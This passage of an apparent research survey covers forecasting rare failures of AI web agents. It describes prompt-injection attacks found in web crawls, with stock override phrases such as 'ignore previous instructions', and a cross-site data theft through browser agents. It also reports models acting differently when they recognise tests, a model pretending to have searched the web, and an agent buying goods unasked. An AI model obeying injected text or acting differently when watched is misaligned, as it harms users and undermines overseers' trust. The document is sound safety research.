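Targeted sampling counts failures, so the tester has to make the agent fail. Extrapolation uses near-misses instead. If a tester can score how close each run came to causing harm, the highest scores in a small test may indicate how high the scores will go over far more runs. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) argue in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that extrapolation may also be safer, because deliberately causing many severe failures can be dangerous even during an evaluation.

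### How the largest loss grows with the number of runs

Let Q(n) be the loss that one run in n exceeds. The largest loss in n runs is typically somewhere near Q(n), so forecasting the worst case means estimating Q(n) for an n much larger than the test. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, explain why this is sometimes possible. For most well-known distributions, the values above a high threshold u approximately follow the same formula, the generalised Pareto distribution:

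P(X > x | X > u) ≈ (1 + γ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/γ)

Here σ sets the scale and γ the shape of the tail. If γ is negative, losses have an upper limit. If it is zero, the tail falls off exponentially, and if it is positive, the tail is heavy. When a share s of runs exceeds the threshold, the formula gives

Q(n) ≈ u + (σ/γ)((ns)^γ − 1)

In a hypothetical test of 10,000 runs, 100 runs lose more than $100, and σ is $50. The forecast then depends on γ:

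| γ | Worst loss in 10,000 runs | Worst loss in a million runs |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (losses can't exceed $200) | $190 | $199 |
| 0 | $330 | $560 |
| 0.5 | $1,000 | $10,000 |

Only the 100 runs above the threshold help to estimate γ, so the estimate is typically off by about 0.1. If the true value is 0, estimates between −0.2 and 0.2 are all plausible. With σ at $50, that range gives forecasts of $310 to $1,430 for the worst loss in a million runs. A lower threshold would include more runs, but the added runs would be more ordinary, and their losses may follow a different pattern.

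The extrapolation is valid only if the tail keeps its shape beyond the largest observed loss and the test includes the kinds of task that produce the worst losses. The test alone can't show whether either condition holds. As Engelke and colleagues note, there is no information where there are no data, so any guarantee needs further assumptions. The losses must also take a range of values. Agent B's runs cost either nothing or $10,000, so they have no tail to extrapolate.

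### Forecasting rare answers from language models

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to grade queries even when none of the answers is harmful. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. The tester can sample many answers to the same query, or calculate the probability of one particular answer from the model's token probabilities.
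2. Convert p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which stretches out the differences between very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n, which gives a forecast of ψ = −(log n + b)/a for the worst of n queries, and convert that back into a probability.

Suppose that among 1,000 queries, the tenth-highest p is 10^−5 and the highest is 10^−3. Going from the worst query in 100 to the worst in 1,000 reduces the size of the exponent from 5 to 3, a factor of 0.6. Extending a line through those two points reduces it by the same factor at each further step, to 1.8 for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.08 for the worst of 100,000. The forecast probabilities are therefore 1.6% and 8.3%, although no query in the test went above 0.1%.

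Using the straight line means assuming that γ is zero for the scores. Jones, Tong and colleagues justify this partly by analogy with how a model's errors fall predictably with more training, and they leave checking for other tail shapes to later work.

The researchers tested the method on two kinds of behaviour. For misuse, a model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, and the researchers measured how likely Claude models from 2024 were to reveal a key fact. For misaligned actions, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 100,000 different system prompts, which are instructions a developer writes, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for as many as 90,000 queries, and for up to 500,000 when forecasting the chance of at least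 one harmful answer.

The table converts their average errors into factors. The baseline assumes that all the scores, not just the highest, follow a normal distribution.

| What they forecast | Typical error | Typical error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: highest p | 50-fold | 230-fold |
| Misuse: share of queries with p above a threshold | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Misuse: chance of at least one harmful answer | 19-fold | 330-fold |
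| Misaligned actions: highest p | 1.1-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Misaligned actions: share of system prompts with p above 50% | 11-fold | 12,500-fold |

The 50-fold error is small in absolute terms because the probabilities were tiny, and the forecasts were off by less than two percentage points on average. When Jones, Tong and colleagues forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten, which suggests that a few very large misses raise the average. The forecast of the highest p was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

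Most of the misuse tests measured the probability of one exact sentence. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for the key fact anywhere in them. The typical error was only about 1.5-fold, over at most 10,000 queries. When every test query had a p below 50% but some query in the larger set was above it, the forecast correctly predicted this 75% of the time.

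Angell and colleagues, who used importance sampling to estimate p more efficiently, also forecast the worst case on new queries. They took 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests and split the 7,725 queries at random into two parts. From the smaller part, they accurately predicted the worst case in the larger one. But nearly every request had rewordings in both parts, so the test covered new wordings of requests already in the smaller part. The extrapolation was also very short, because the larger part was only 2.3 times the size of the smaller.

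### Why forecasts come out too low

Schwarzer and Niekum worked out where the errors in this method come from. For the highest score in the larger set, they show that

forecast − actual ≈ T + C − G

T is random noise with the same distribution for every model, apart from its scale. With ten points, it tends to make the forecast too high. C reflects how far the true tail bends away from a straight line, and can push the forecast too high or too low. G appears if the larger set contains a rare, dangerous kind of input that the small set lacks, and it always pushes the forecast too low.

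They took real chatbot messages that a public dataset marks as toxic and forecast the highest probability, across these messages, that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 messages to 2,050, only about eight times as many, was too low by a factor of about 60.

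If common inputs carry little information about rare ones, a better forecasting formula can't help. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model. At each training step, they split a large set of inputs at random into a small set and a large one, forecast the large set's highest scores from the small set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error.

A model can become more predictable by behaving worse. In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, training only to reduce forecast error cut the squared error from 2.9 to 0.33 but raised the highest chance of a leak from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore ignores any adjustment that would raise an input's risk score.

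With that rule, the squared error in the password game fell by a factor of about 60, so the error itself fell nearly eightfold. Ordinary safety training, which only lowers the risk scores, reduced the squared error by a factor of less than six. Both methods made leaks far less likely. In a second test, an agent crossed a simulated grid with occasional traps. The squared error fell by a factor of 14, about the same as with ordinary training, and the agent's average performance improved by 27%.

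Performance fell more on the toxic messages. In the first attempts, both this method and ordinary safety training ruined the model's replies. A gentler version left 79 of 80 replies to ordinary prompts normal, but it reduced the squared error only 3.2-fold, which cuts the error itself by less than half. Seven of the 40 test sets didn't improve.

The method also needs examples of the rare inputs. When the small sets in the password game contained only the mildest type of attack, the squared error of the untrained model's forecast more than quadrupled. Training corrected this, but it required samples of the stronger attacks. Such training could make an agent more predictable on types of website that are rare but known to the developer. There is little reason to expect the same for types nobody has thought of.

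### How few runs a tail average uses

CVaR, the average harm of the worst runs, doesn't require extrapolation. But in a test of 1,000 runs, the estimate for the worst 1% depends on only ten runs. For Agent B, whose true CVaR at that level is $500, such a test has a 61% chance of containing no loss and giving an estimate of $0. A single $10,000 loss gives an estimate of $1,000, so no test of this size can give the right answer. With 10,000 runs, the estimate would be right on average but typically off by about 45%.

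A spectral risk measure is a more general average that can give the very worst runs extra weight:

M = ∫₀¹ w(u) q(u) du

As before, q(u) is the harm threshold that the worst fraction u of runs exceed. The weights w(u) add up to 1 and never increase as the runs get milder. CVaR is the special case in which every run in the worst fraction has the same weight and all others have none. To estimate M, the tester sorts the runs by harm and takes the weighted average of their harm. Putting extra weight on the worst runs makes the estimate depend on even fewer runs.

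A fitted tail can steady the estimate, but agents with similar CVaRs may still have very different worst cases. In the earlier example with a $100 threshold, the CVaR over the worst 1% is u + σ/(1 − γ), or $133, $150 and $200 for the three values of γ. The worst losses in a million runs were $199, $560 and $10,000 for the same values of γ. If γ is 1 or more, the CVaR is infinite.

### Agents that limit their own tail risk

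Two recent projects use these measures to control an agent's behaviour. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* describes a check that runs before each action. The software samples 200 possible outputs for the proposed action, scores the risk of each, and takes a weighted average of roughly the worst 5%. If that average exceeds what remains of the task's risk budget, the agent has to try something else. After repeated failures, it stops.

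The weighted average uses 11 of the 200 samples, and the largest weight is only about 5% greater than the smallest, so the average is almost the same as CVaR. Yet removing the weighting raised GPT-4o's attack success rate on one benchmark from 40% to 68%, which seems too large an effect for such similar weights.

Across four models, the full method lowered the average success rate of indirect prompt injection on that benchmark from 49% to 30%. It used 2.3 times as much computing as an undefended agent. In a separate test with GPT-4o, it missed 4% of risky cases but flagged 37% of harmless ones. The three benchmarks test agents that call software tools, not agents on a broad sample of websites. The tail also consists of the agent's possible outputs at one moment, so it doesn't measure how harm varies from site to site.

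Ma, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Web Agent Agentic Reinforcement Learning Decision Model Under Multi-Cost and Failure Risk*, train a web agent with a penalty on CVaR. The penalty uses a standard form of the measure that suits gradual adjustment:

CVaR = min over η of (η + E[max(Z − η, 0)]/α)

Z is the loss from a run, and α is the fraction of runs in the tail. The best η is the threshold where the tail begins, so only runs with losses above it add to the penalty. Ma and colleagues set α to 10% or 20%. A narrower tail would be harder to train on because a batch of 64 runs, for example, contains about six from the worst 10% and usually none from the worst 1%.

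Ma and colleagues used 30 to 70 site templates and 800 to 1,500 tasks, such as comparing prices and submitting forms. The agent trained with a conditional value at risk (CVaR) term had a completion rate of 80.5%, compared with 72.3% for the agent trained without constraints, and a failure rate of 12.5%, compared with 18.2%. The two agents were also trained with different penalties for failure, so the CVaR term may not explain all of the improvement. The failures counted include failed form submissions and blocked requests, and most of them harm nobody. Ma and colleagues report no CVaR for the finished agent and no separate results on sites left out of training. The experiment is evidence that training can reduce common failures on a few dozen types of site, but it doesn't test rare, severe failures on unfamiliar sites.

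### Would the forecasts hold on the web?

To apply the forecasting method to a web agent, a tester would replace each query with a scenario and let p be the chance that a run ends in a catastrophic action. Estimating p requires repeated runs on a site that can be reset. A test of 1,000 scenarios with 100 runs each would cost about $57,000 to $537,000 at the prices for Online-Mind2Web. Most scenarios with a p well below 1% would show no failures in 100 runs, and fitting the line requires ten scenarios with at least one failure each. The tester could save money by stopping early on scenarios that are clearly not among the ten worst.

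The fitted line can underestimate the worst case when the sample misses a kind of site. Suppose one task in 20,000 leads to a type of payroll portal where the agent deletes a record half the time. A test of 1,000 tasks has a 95% chance of missing these portals. If it does, and the other tasks behave like the queries in the worked example, the forecast p for the worst of 100,000 tasks is 8.3%. The true figure is 50%, because about five of those tasks should lead to the portals.

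Choosing test sites that resemble real use doesn't necessarily prevent this. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still have very different extremes. Websites also change constantly, and *Agentic Trading* (2026), on language-model agents in finance, notes that measures such as CVaR assume a distribution that stays the same.

Attackers cause a different problem, because the forecast treats scenarios as random draws. If the worst of 100,000 pages has a p of 8.3% and only one agent visits it, the expected number of breaches from that page is 0.083. An attacker who finds the page can put it in front of 10,000 agents, which raises the expected number to 830. Attackers can also improve their methods, but Jones, Tong and colleagues tested only attackers that don't adapt. In Anthropic's coding tests, further training raised one automated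 attacker's success rate from 2.68% to 90.93%. Extrapolating from the weaker attacker's results would at best have predicted what that attacker could do with more attempts.

Jones, Tong and colleagues reply that developers can keep checking the forecast once people are using the model. After each new batch of queries, the developer can use the highest p so far to measure the current danger, then refit the line to estimate how much longer use can safely continue. This is a good argument for releasing an agent in stages. In the worked example, the developer would expect a highest p of 1.6% after 10,000 tasks. If it turned out to be 10%, the developer could pause before letting the agent attempt 100,000. Checks on real traffic could also reveal new types of site, if the developer can rerun the tasks safely enough to estimate p.

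Refitting works for risks that grow gradually and give some warning. It comes too late for the first users of the payroll portal if the first sign of trouble is a deleted record. If a popular site changes its checkout page overnight, or an attacker publishes a page that works on thousands of copies of the agent, most of the harm may occur before the next refit. Leaks of private data are even harder to handle, because the user may never notice them and the developer would keep refitting the line to runs wrongly counted as harmless.

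## Evidence from the live web and from deployed systems

Observing the live web and deployed systems can partly show how often agents meet pages that make them fail, which tests on copied or generated sites can't. Researchers have searched over a billion public pages for instructions aimed at AI systems, and OpenAI has compared its forecasts of misbehaviour with what its models did after release.

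### Injected instructions in public crawls

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot. They collected phrases from known attacks, such as "ignore previous instructions", and substituted synonyms to produce 3,963 variants. They found 27,860 matches for these variants.

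Many matches were harmless, because tutorials and news articles quote the same phrases. The researchers grouped similar matches, read them in context, and kept those that worked as instructions to an AI system. That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. They found another 3,312 through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, which brings the total to 15,387.

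Only the Common Crawl figures give a rate, because the researchers used the other two sources specifically to look for injections. About 0.8 pages per 100,000 in the crawl (one in 124,000) contained at least one injection. Dividing the 15,387 injections by 1.2 billion pages gives 1.3 per 100,000, which is too high because the 15,387 includes injections from outside the crawl and counts some pages more than once.

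The rate is close to the hypothetical one in 100,000 used earlier for pages with strong attacks, but few of these injections are strong attacks. This table shows the injections' apparent purposes. Some have more than one.

| Purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them output nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 1,795 |
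| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the task for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, a source or a person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

The most common wording among the injections in the crawl is an instruction to the AI to return random numbers. Site owners wrote roughly 81% of the injections, and many of these owners seem to want to keep automated visitors from reusing their content.

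The disruptive group includes 157 injections that contain commands, such as one to delete a database table. These and the attempts to steal data make up about 1% of the total and appear on at most 151 pages. Even if all of those pages came from Common Crawl, that would be one page in eight million.

The page count also depends on a small number of sites. The 9,676 pages come from 285 hosts, an average of 34 pages each, and one template appeared on 1,463 pages of two hosts. A few large sites adding or removing an injection could change the rate per page a lot while barely changing the rate per host, which is about one in 87,000.

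Injections were less common on the 10,000 most popular domains in the Tranco list than on lower-ranked ones, and the rate rose sharply beyond rank 100,000. Banking and air travel sites had relatively low rates, while job boards and shops had elevated rates even among popular sites. A benchmark of well-known sites therefore under-represents pages with injections.

Most of the injections weren't new. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained one.

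### Do models obey these instructions?

Khodayari and colleagues took 100 different injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs.

| What the model received | Followed the injection | Failed with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text of the page | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Structured snapshot of the rendered page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
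| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The errors occurred because HTML and full responses were too long for some models, so the low rates for those formats partly reflect runs that crashed before the model could obey any instruction. Plain text was the riskiest format, probably because it removes the markup that shows an instruction was hidden from human readers.

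Small open models followed the injection in 4.2% of runs, and the two closed commercial models did so in 0.6% (five of 800 runs). In six runs, a model pointed out the malicious instruction but still followed it.

None of the models had tools, so the test can't show whether an agent would have made a payment or deleted anything. The test also weighted every distinct injection equally, although 54 templates account for 95% of cases on the web.

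Many web agents would never receive most of these instructions. About half of the 15,387 are in HTTP headers, which a server sends with a page but a browser doesn't display. Others are in code comments or metadata. An agent that works from screenshots or the accessibility tree receives neither headers nor comments. When the researchers loaded the pages in January 2026, they found only 236 injections that a person could see. An agent reading the accessibility tree would receive somewhat more, since white text on a white background still appears there.

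### Google's scan

Google reported a similar search in *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026). It looked for suspicious phrases in several monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, each with two to three billion pages. Its Gemini model then classified each match by intent and by whether the text seemed out of place on the page. People reviewed the results.

Most of the injections Google found were pranks, self-promotion, guidance for AI summaries, or attempts to deter AI visitors. One site lured them to a second page that never finishes loading. A small number of injections tried to steal data, and some told the AI to delete all the files on the user's machine. Google thought the deletion command was unlikely to work, and saw little use of the more advanced techniques that researchers had published.

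Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the counts. The rise could easily be chance if it was from 25 to 33, but not if it was from 2,500 to 3,300, unless a few sites produced most of the new pages.

### What these searches miss

Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections they found openly try to replace the model's task, and Google describes the attempts it found as unsophisticated. Both findings are partly a result of the method, because searching for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" mostly finds attacks that use them. Such a search would miss an attack written as a plausible business message, which contains none of the listed phrases, and injections in other languages or in images.

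Some attackers try to evade such searches. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an example in *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026). A scam page selling "military glasses" contained 24 attempts to persuade an AI reviewer to approve it as an advert. Some of the text had invisible characters between the letters, or Cyrillic letters in place of Latin ones that look the same. Other parts existed only as encoded data until a script decoded them after a delay.

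A crawl that saves a page without running its scripts would miss any text those scripts decode. Common Crawl also leaves out pages behind a login, most social media and people's email. A hostile site can recognise a crawler and send it a harmless page, but send a different one to an AI agent. Adverts are another gap, because they often come from a separate server and change with each visit.

Some instructions to AI systems, however, are benign. Unit 42's own article opens with an instruction to AI agents not to follow the commands it quotes.

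Khodayari and colleagues call their result a lower bound on explicit, text-based injections on the public web, but it isn't a lower bound on how often agents encounter them. The crawl counts every page equally, while users send agents mainly to popular sites, where the researchers found fewer injections. An agent used mostly on Google Docs and Amazon might encounter fewer than one injection per 124,000 pages.

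Attackers can also make agents encounter a malicious page far more often than its share of the crawl suggests. Zscaler, a security company, found two campaigns that hid instructions for agents in web pages, one a payment scam and the other an imitation of a cryptocurrency platform. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, the attackers first pushed their pages up the search results to make agents more likely to find them. An agent searching for related software could reach such a page on its first click, even though the page would be a negligible fraction of a crawl of 1.2 billion pages.

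### Seven browsers with built-in agents

An agent that obeys a hostile page can do more damage if it has access to the user's other sites. Browsers normally separate sites through the same-origin policy, which prevents a page on one site from reading or changing content on another. For example, an attacker's page in one tab can't read the bank balance shown in the next.

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) examined whether browser agents weaken this protection. In January and February 2026, they built test sites at the University of Washington and tried the same kinds of request on seven browsers. They tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas with and without Agent Mode, which lets it act on pages. In the table below, a frame is a part of a page that shows content from another address.

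| Browser agent | Reads frames from other sites | Reads passwords shown as dots | Types into pages when the user asks | Typed what the page told it to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | No | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | No | With permission | With permission |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes, if logged in | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
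| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |

Atlas in Agent Mode met every condition for stealing data across sites, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated the theft on their own test pages. The attacker's page contains a frame from another site and an instruction to the agent. When the user asks for a summary, the agent includes the frame's content and types the summary into a form on the attacker's page. The form then automatically sends the summary to the attacker.

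The attack also worked in reverse, with content in the frame stealing from the page around it. This version is probably more dangerous, because sensitive sites often block other pages from embedding them, while ordinary sites routinely show adverts in frames. An agent could therefore encounter an attack on a reputable site whose owner did nothing wrong.

Gemini, Claude and Comet also had the necessary access, but they refused the page's instructions. These refusals are weak evidence of safety, because the researchers didn't try to write sophisticated injections and other attackers have beaten model defences that looked strong. The test that Atlas failed was also easy for an attacker, because the user had told the agent to do what the page instructed. OpenAI declined the researchers' report, saying it didn't include a full end-to-end prompt injection attack.

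For these four agents, the separation between sites is only as strong as the model's resistance to prompt injection. Firefox, by contrast, gives the model only the text of the outer page, so the model has no frame content to leak. An engineer can check this limit in the code. For several of the other browsers, the tests couldn't show whether the agent was unable to do something or merely declined to.

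Claude for Chrome is a browser extension and could run its own code inside any page it had access to. Anthropic blocks it from some sensitive sites, such as banks. Roesner and Kohlbrenner still warn users about it in particular, and advise caution with all browser agents. The results describe the versions available in early 2026, which the companies may have changed since.

The study also found a risk that involves no injected command. Atlas, Gemini and Comet could draw on earlier chats when answering questions about a new page. For example, a user might visit a phishing site that gives a false phone number for their bank, and ask the agent about it. When the user asks for the bank's number weeks later, the agent could repeat the false one. Most benchmarks start every run with an empty memory on a single site, so they can't detect a failure that begins on one site and causes harm on another.

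### Attempts, demonstrations and confirmed losses

Attackers have written web pages that target agents able to spend money. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes examples found by the security company Forcepoint. One page contained the full details of a PayPal transaction and step-by-step instructions for an agent, and another was designed to route payments to a donation link. Some templates appeared on several domains, which suggests that attackers share tools. Neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

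Confirmed victims are much harder to find. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, states that the two campaigns Zscaler reported caused financial losses, but this summary is AI-generated and names no victim. Zscaler itself describes what the pages attempted and its tests on an agent it had built. Unit 42 likewise knew of no confirmed case of the scam page's method fooling an advert reviewer in actual use.

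A user did lose money when Operator bought eggs without asking, though the amount was small and no attacker was involved.

Demonstrations on commercial products are more common. Horne (2026), in *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*, reports that a security firm got all six tools it tested to leak data by presenting the request as part of a game. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, covers four research teams that broke AI agents in different ways within ten days. These results show that the products were vulnerable at the time, but not whether criminals used the same methods or how often an ordinary user would have encountered them.

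The shortage of confirmed victims is only weak evidence of safety. People whose agent leaks a confidential email may never find out, and those who notice a wrong purchase may blame themselves or get a refund without telling anyone else. Security companies often can't tell which attacks succeed either, so Unit 42 rates attacks by what the attacker intended.

Estimating a failure rate from incident counts also requires knowing how many tasks agents carried out. Ten confirmed losses would mean a rate of one in 100,000 if agents had carried out a million comparable tasks, but one in 100 million if they had carried out a billion. Unreported losses weaken the evidence from a count of zero, just as failures missed by a judge weaken the evidence from a test in which it found none. After a million independent tasks with no reported catastrophic action, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.0003%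 if every victim would report one, but 0.03% if only one in 100 would.

Past losses may also be a poor guide to future ones because attackers respond as more people use agents. Google points out that attackers weigh the resources an attack requires against its benefits, and that until recently AI systems often couldn't carry out a malicious action reliably even once compromised. Attacking agents becomes more profitable as more of them gain access to email and payment cards. If the number of users grew tenfold, losses could grow by much more than that, because each user might also meet more attacks. Khodayari and colleagues found that the injections were mostly fixed text that wasn't tailored to the agent reading it, and they warn that later ones may be better tailored.

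### Replaying real conversations with a new model

A developer has better records than an outside observer, including the number of conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI uses past conversations to forecast the behaviour of a model it hasn't released yet:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent traffic. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
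2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and have another model count the familiar kinds with a fixed set of instructions.
4. After release, repeat the count on real conversations with the new model and compare it with the forecast.

This solves much of the sampling problem that benchmarks have. Users have already produced situations in roughly the right proportions, so the developer doesn't need to decide which ones are typical.

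The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models in the GPT-5 series. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models, and the researchers removed identifying information. They excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use.

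OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error factor of 1.5 for its forecasts. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000. These forecasts are far more accurate than the extrapolations described earlier, which used small samples of queries to predict the worst case in a much larger set. But the task is also easier, because the forecasts are of average rates in traffic similar to the sample.

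The most careful test was on GPT-5.4. The researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the real figures, although the forecasts included a software change they made after the model's release. They compared these forecasts with a simple baseline in which every rate stayed the same as for the previous model. The simulation was more accurate than the baseline for 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better, so the data didn't support their hypothesis that it would beat the baseline.

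The simulation did better when behaviour changed. For categories whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, it was closer than the no-change assumption in eight of 11 cases. In 13 cases with a large change, it correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 12 times, compared with seven times for OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts. Developers most need to foresee large changes, but they can't know beforehand which categories will have them.

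The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 involved its browser tool, which the model sometimes used as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this gap to differences between the simulated and real environments. If the two had matched perfectly, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

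However, an automated search of simulated replies would have revealed the same behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. The researchers ran this search only after the release, and the behaviour is the only new kind of misbehaviour they know of in the traffic they studied. Because it was fairly common, this single example can't establish how well the search would find rarer kinds.

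### How rare a failure the replay can find

Williams and colleagues set the threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about one reply in 33,000 (0.003%). OpenAI gives a limit of one in 200,000 messages for the behaviours the method can measure. The figures may differ because counting a known behaviour takes fewer examples than noticing an unfamiliar one.

Both are high for catastrophic actions. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations, as in importance sampling, but add that this wouldn't help if the danger came from a new ability that old conversations never require. For example, the records of a chatbot that couldn't make payments contain no failed payments.

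The forecasts can also go out of date before a model is replaced. The rates of many misbehaviours varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next. Some of this variation may be due to OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions, but the researchers think that using only the most recent conversations would improve the forecasts.

Outside researchers can't use private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error factor was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own data, which is good enough for a rough independent check of a chatbot. Williams and colleagues note that agents would need a separate validation. WildChat also contains only chats, not the websites and account contents that a web agent's records would need.

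### Why websites are hard to simulate

Replaying a chat with a new model requires only the chat's text. Replaying an agent's session is harder because the agent's next step depends on what its tools return, and the new model may take an action that the old one never tried. Letting an unreleased model act on the user's real accounts could cause the harm that the developer wants to predict.

Williams and colleagues tested a solution on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees. Another language model simulated the tools' responses. It could look at the original session, run commands on a copy of the code from that time, search a database of earlier tool responses, and read from network services without changing them.

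A judge model then compared a real and a simulated continuation of each session to identify the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of them. Random guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.4's rates of misbehaviour in simulated sessions were also close to those in real sessions.

Websites lack most of what made this work. A developer can copy a code repository as it was on a given day, but not an airline's booking system or a clinic's patient records. If the old agent opened the second search result and the new one opens the fourth, nobody has a record of what the fourth page contained that day or knows what would have happened if the agent had submitted the form on it. Reading a live site is sometimes possible, but submitting a form changes the site.

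A model could generate the missing pages, but they would probably be ordinary. The judge's score shows that simulated sessions look realistic on average, but a simulator could get the same score without ever producing a server that confirms a change and fails to save it. Even if such a fault occurs only once in 10,000 responses, leaving it out could remove most of the rare failures being measured. Errors also accumulate over a long session, since each generated page affects the agent's next choice. The ChatGPT forecasts simulated only a single reply, whereas a web agent may take dozens of steps before it does any harm.

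Replay could work better on sites that the developer or a business customer controls. A company that uses an agent on its own ordering system could save the system's state before each session and later restore it for the new model. This would produce good evidence about that system but very little about the long tail.

### When a model recognises a test

An agent may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, complete records of conversations and asked whether each came from real use or a test. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 98.9–100% of those from conventional tests. Most of these judgements seemed to be based on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

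The researchers also looked for such thoughts in the model's own reasoning as it worked.

| | Real use | Simulated conversations | Two groups of alignment tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated that it was in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% and 26.8% |
| Reasoned about how people would check its work | 0.12% | 0.076% | 76.0% and 61.9% |

The first alignment figure in each row is for tests of whether the model cheats to get a better score, and the second for tests of whether it schemes against its developers. In the researchers' measurements, these thoughts were also more likely to influence the model's decisions in the alignment tests than in the simulated conversations. The figures may be too low, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

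None of these were web-agent tests, but copied websites contain similar clues. The shops have invented customers, the mailboxes are nearly empty, and the same imitation of a well-known site appears across many tasks. An agent that recognises these clues might ask for confirmation before a payment in the test but not in real use. More runs would then make the estimate more precise but would not correct this bias.

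Testers could repeat the first measurement on their own benchmarks by mixing records of test runs with records of real sessions and asking the agent's model to tell them apart. They have less reason to worry if it can't. If it can, they still need to find out whether the agent acts differently in tests, for example by adding realistic account histories to the same tasks and checking whether it becomes less careful.

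## What each measurement can tell someone deciding on release

A developer has to decide whether to release a web agent, which sites it may use, which actions need the user's confirmation, and when to withdraw it. Average scores, tail estimates, adversarial tests and live monitoring each help with some of these decisions, but none settles how much risk is acceptable. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) points out that after a red-team report reveals unsafe behaviour, someone still has to judge whether the risk is tolerable and whether the developer can reduce it.

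### Releasing the agent

The success rate shows whether the agent is useful enough to justify any risk, but not how large the risk is. To judge that, the developer needs a tail estimate to compare with a limit set in advance, such as one loss of $1,000 or more per 100,000 tasks. The estimate applies only to the kinds of site in the sampling frame, and only if nobody is changing the pages in response to the agent.

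An adversarial test can give a good reason not to release an agent, but a low attack success rate depends heavily on who attacked. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) tried hand-written attack templates on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in multi-step web tasks, and none of 140 attempts succeeded. But Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that professional red-teamers' attacks succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 in 50.7% of browser attempts without safeguards. The two tests used different software around the model, but a developer who had seen only the first would have badly underestimated the risk. Saban attributes most of the high rates in earlier papers to attack text optimised by a program, but Anthropic's result suggests that skilled people can write effective attacks too.

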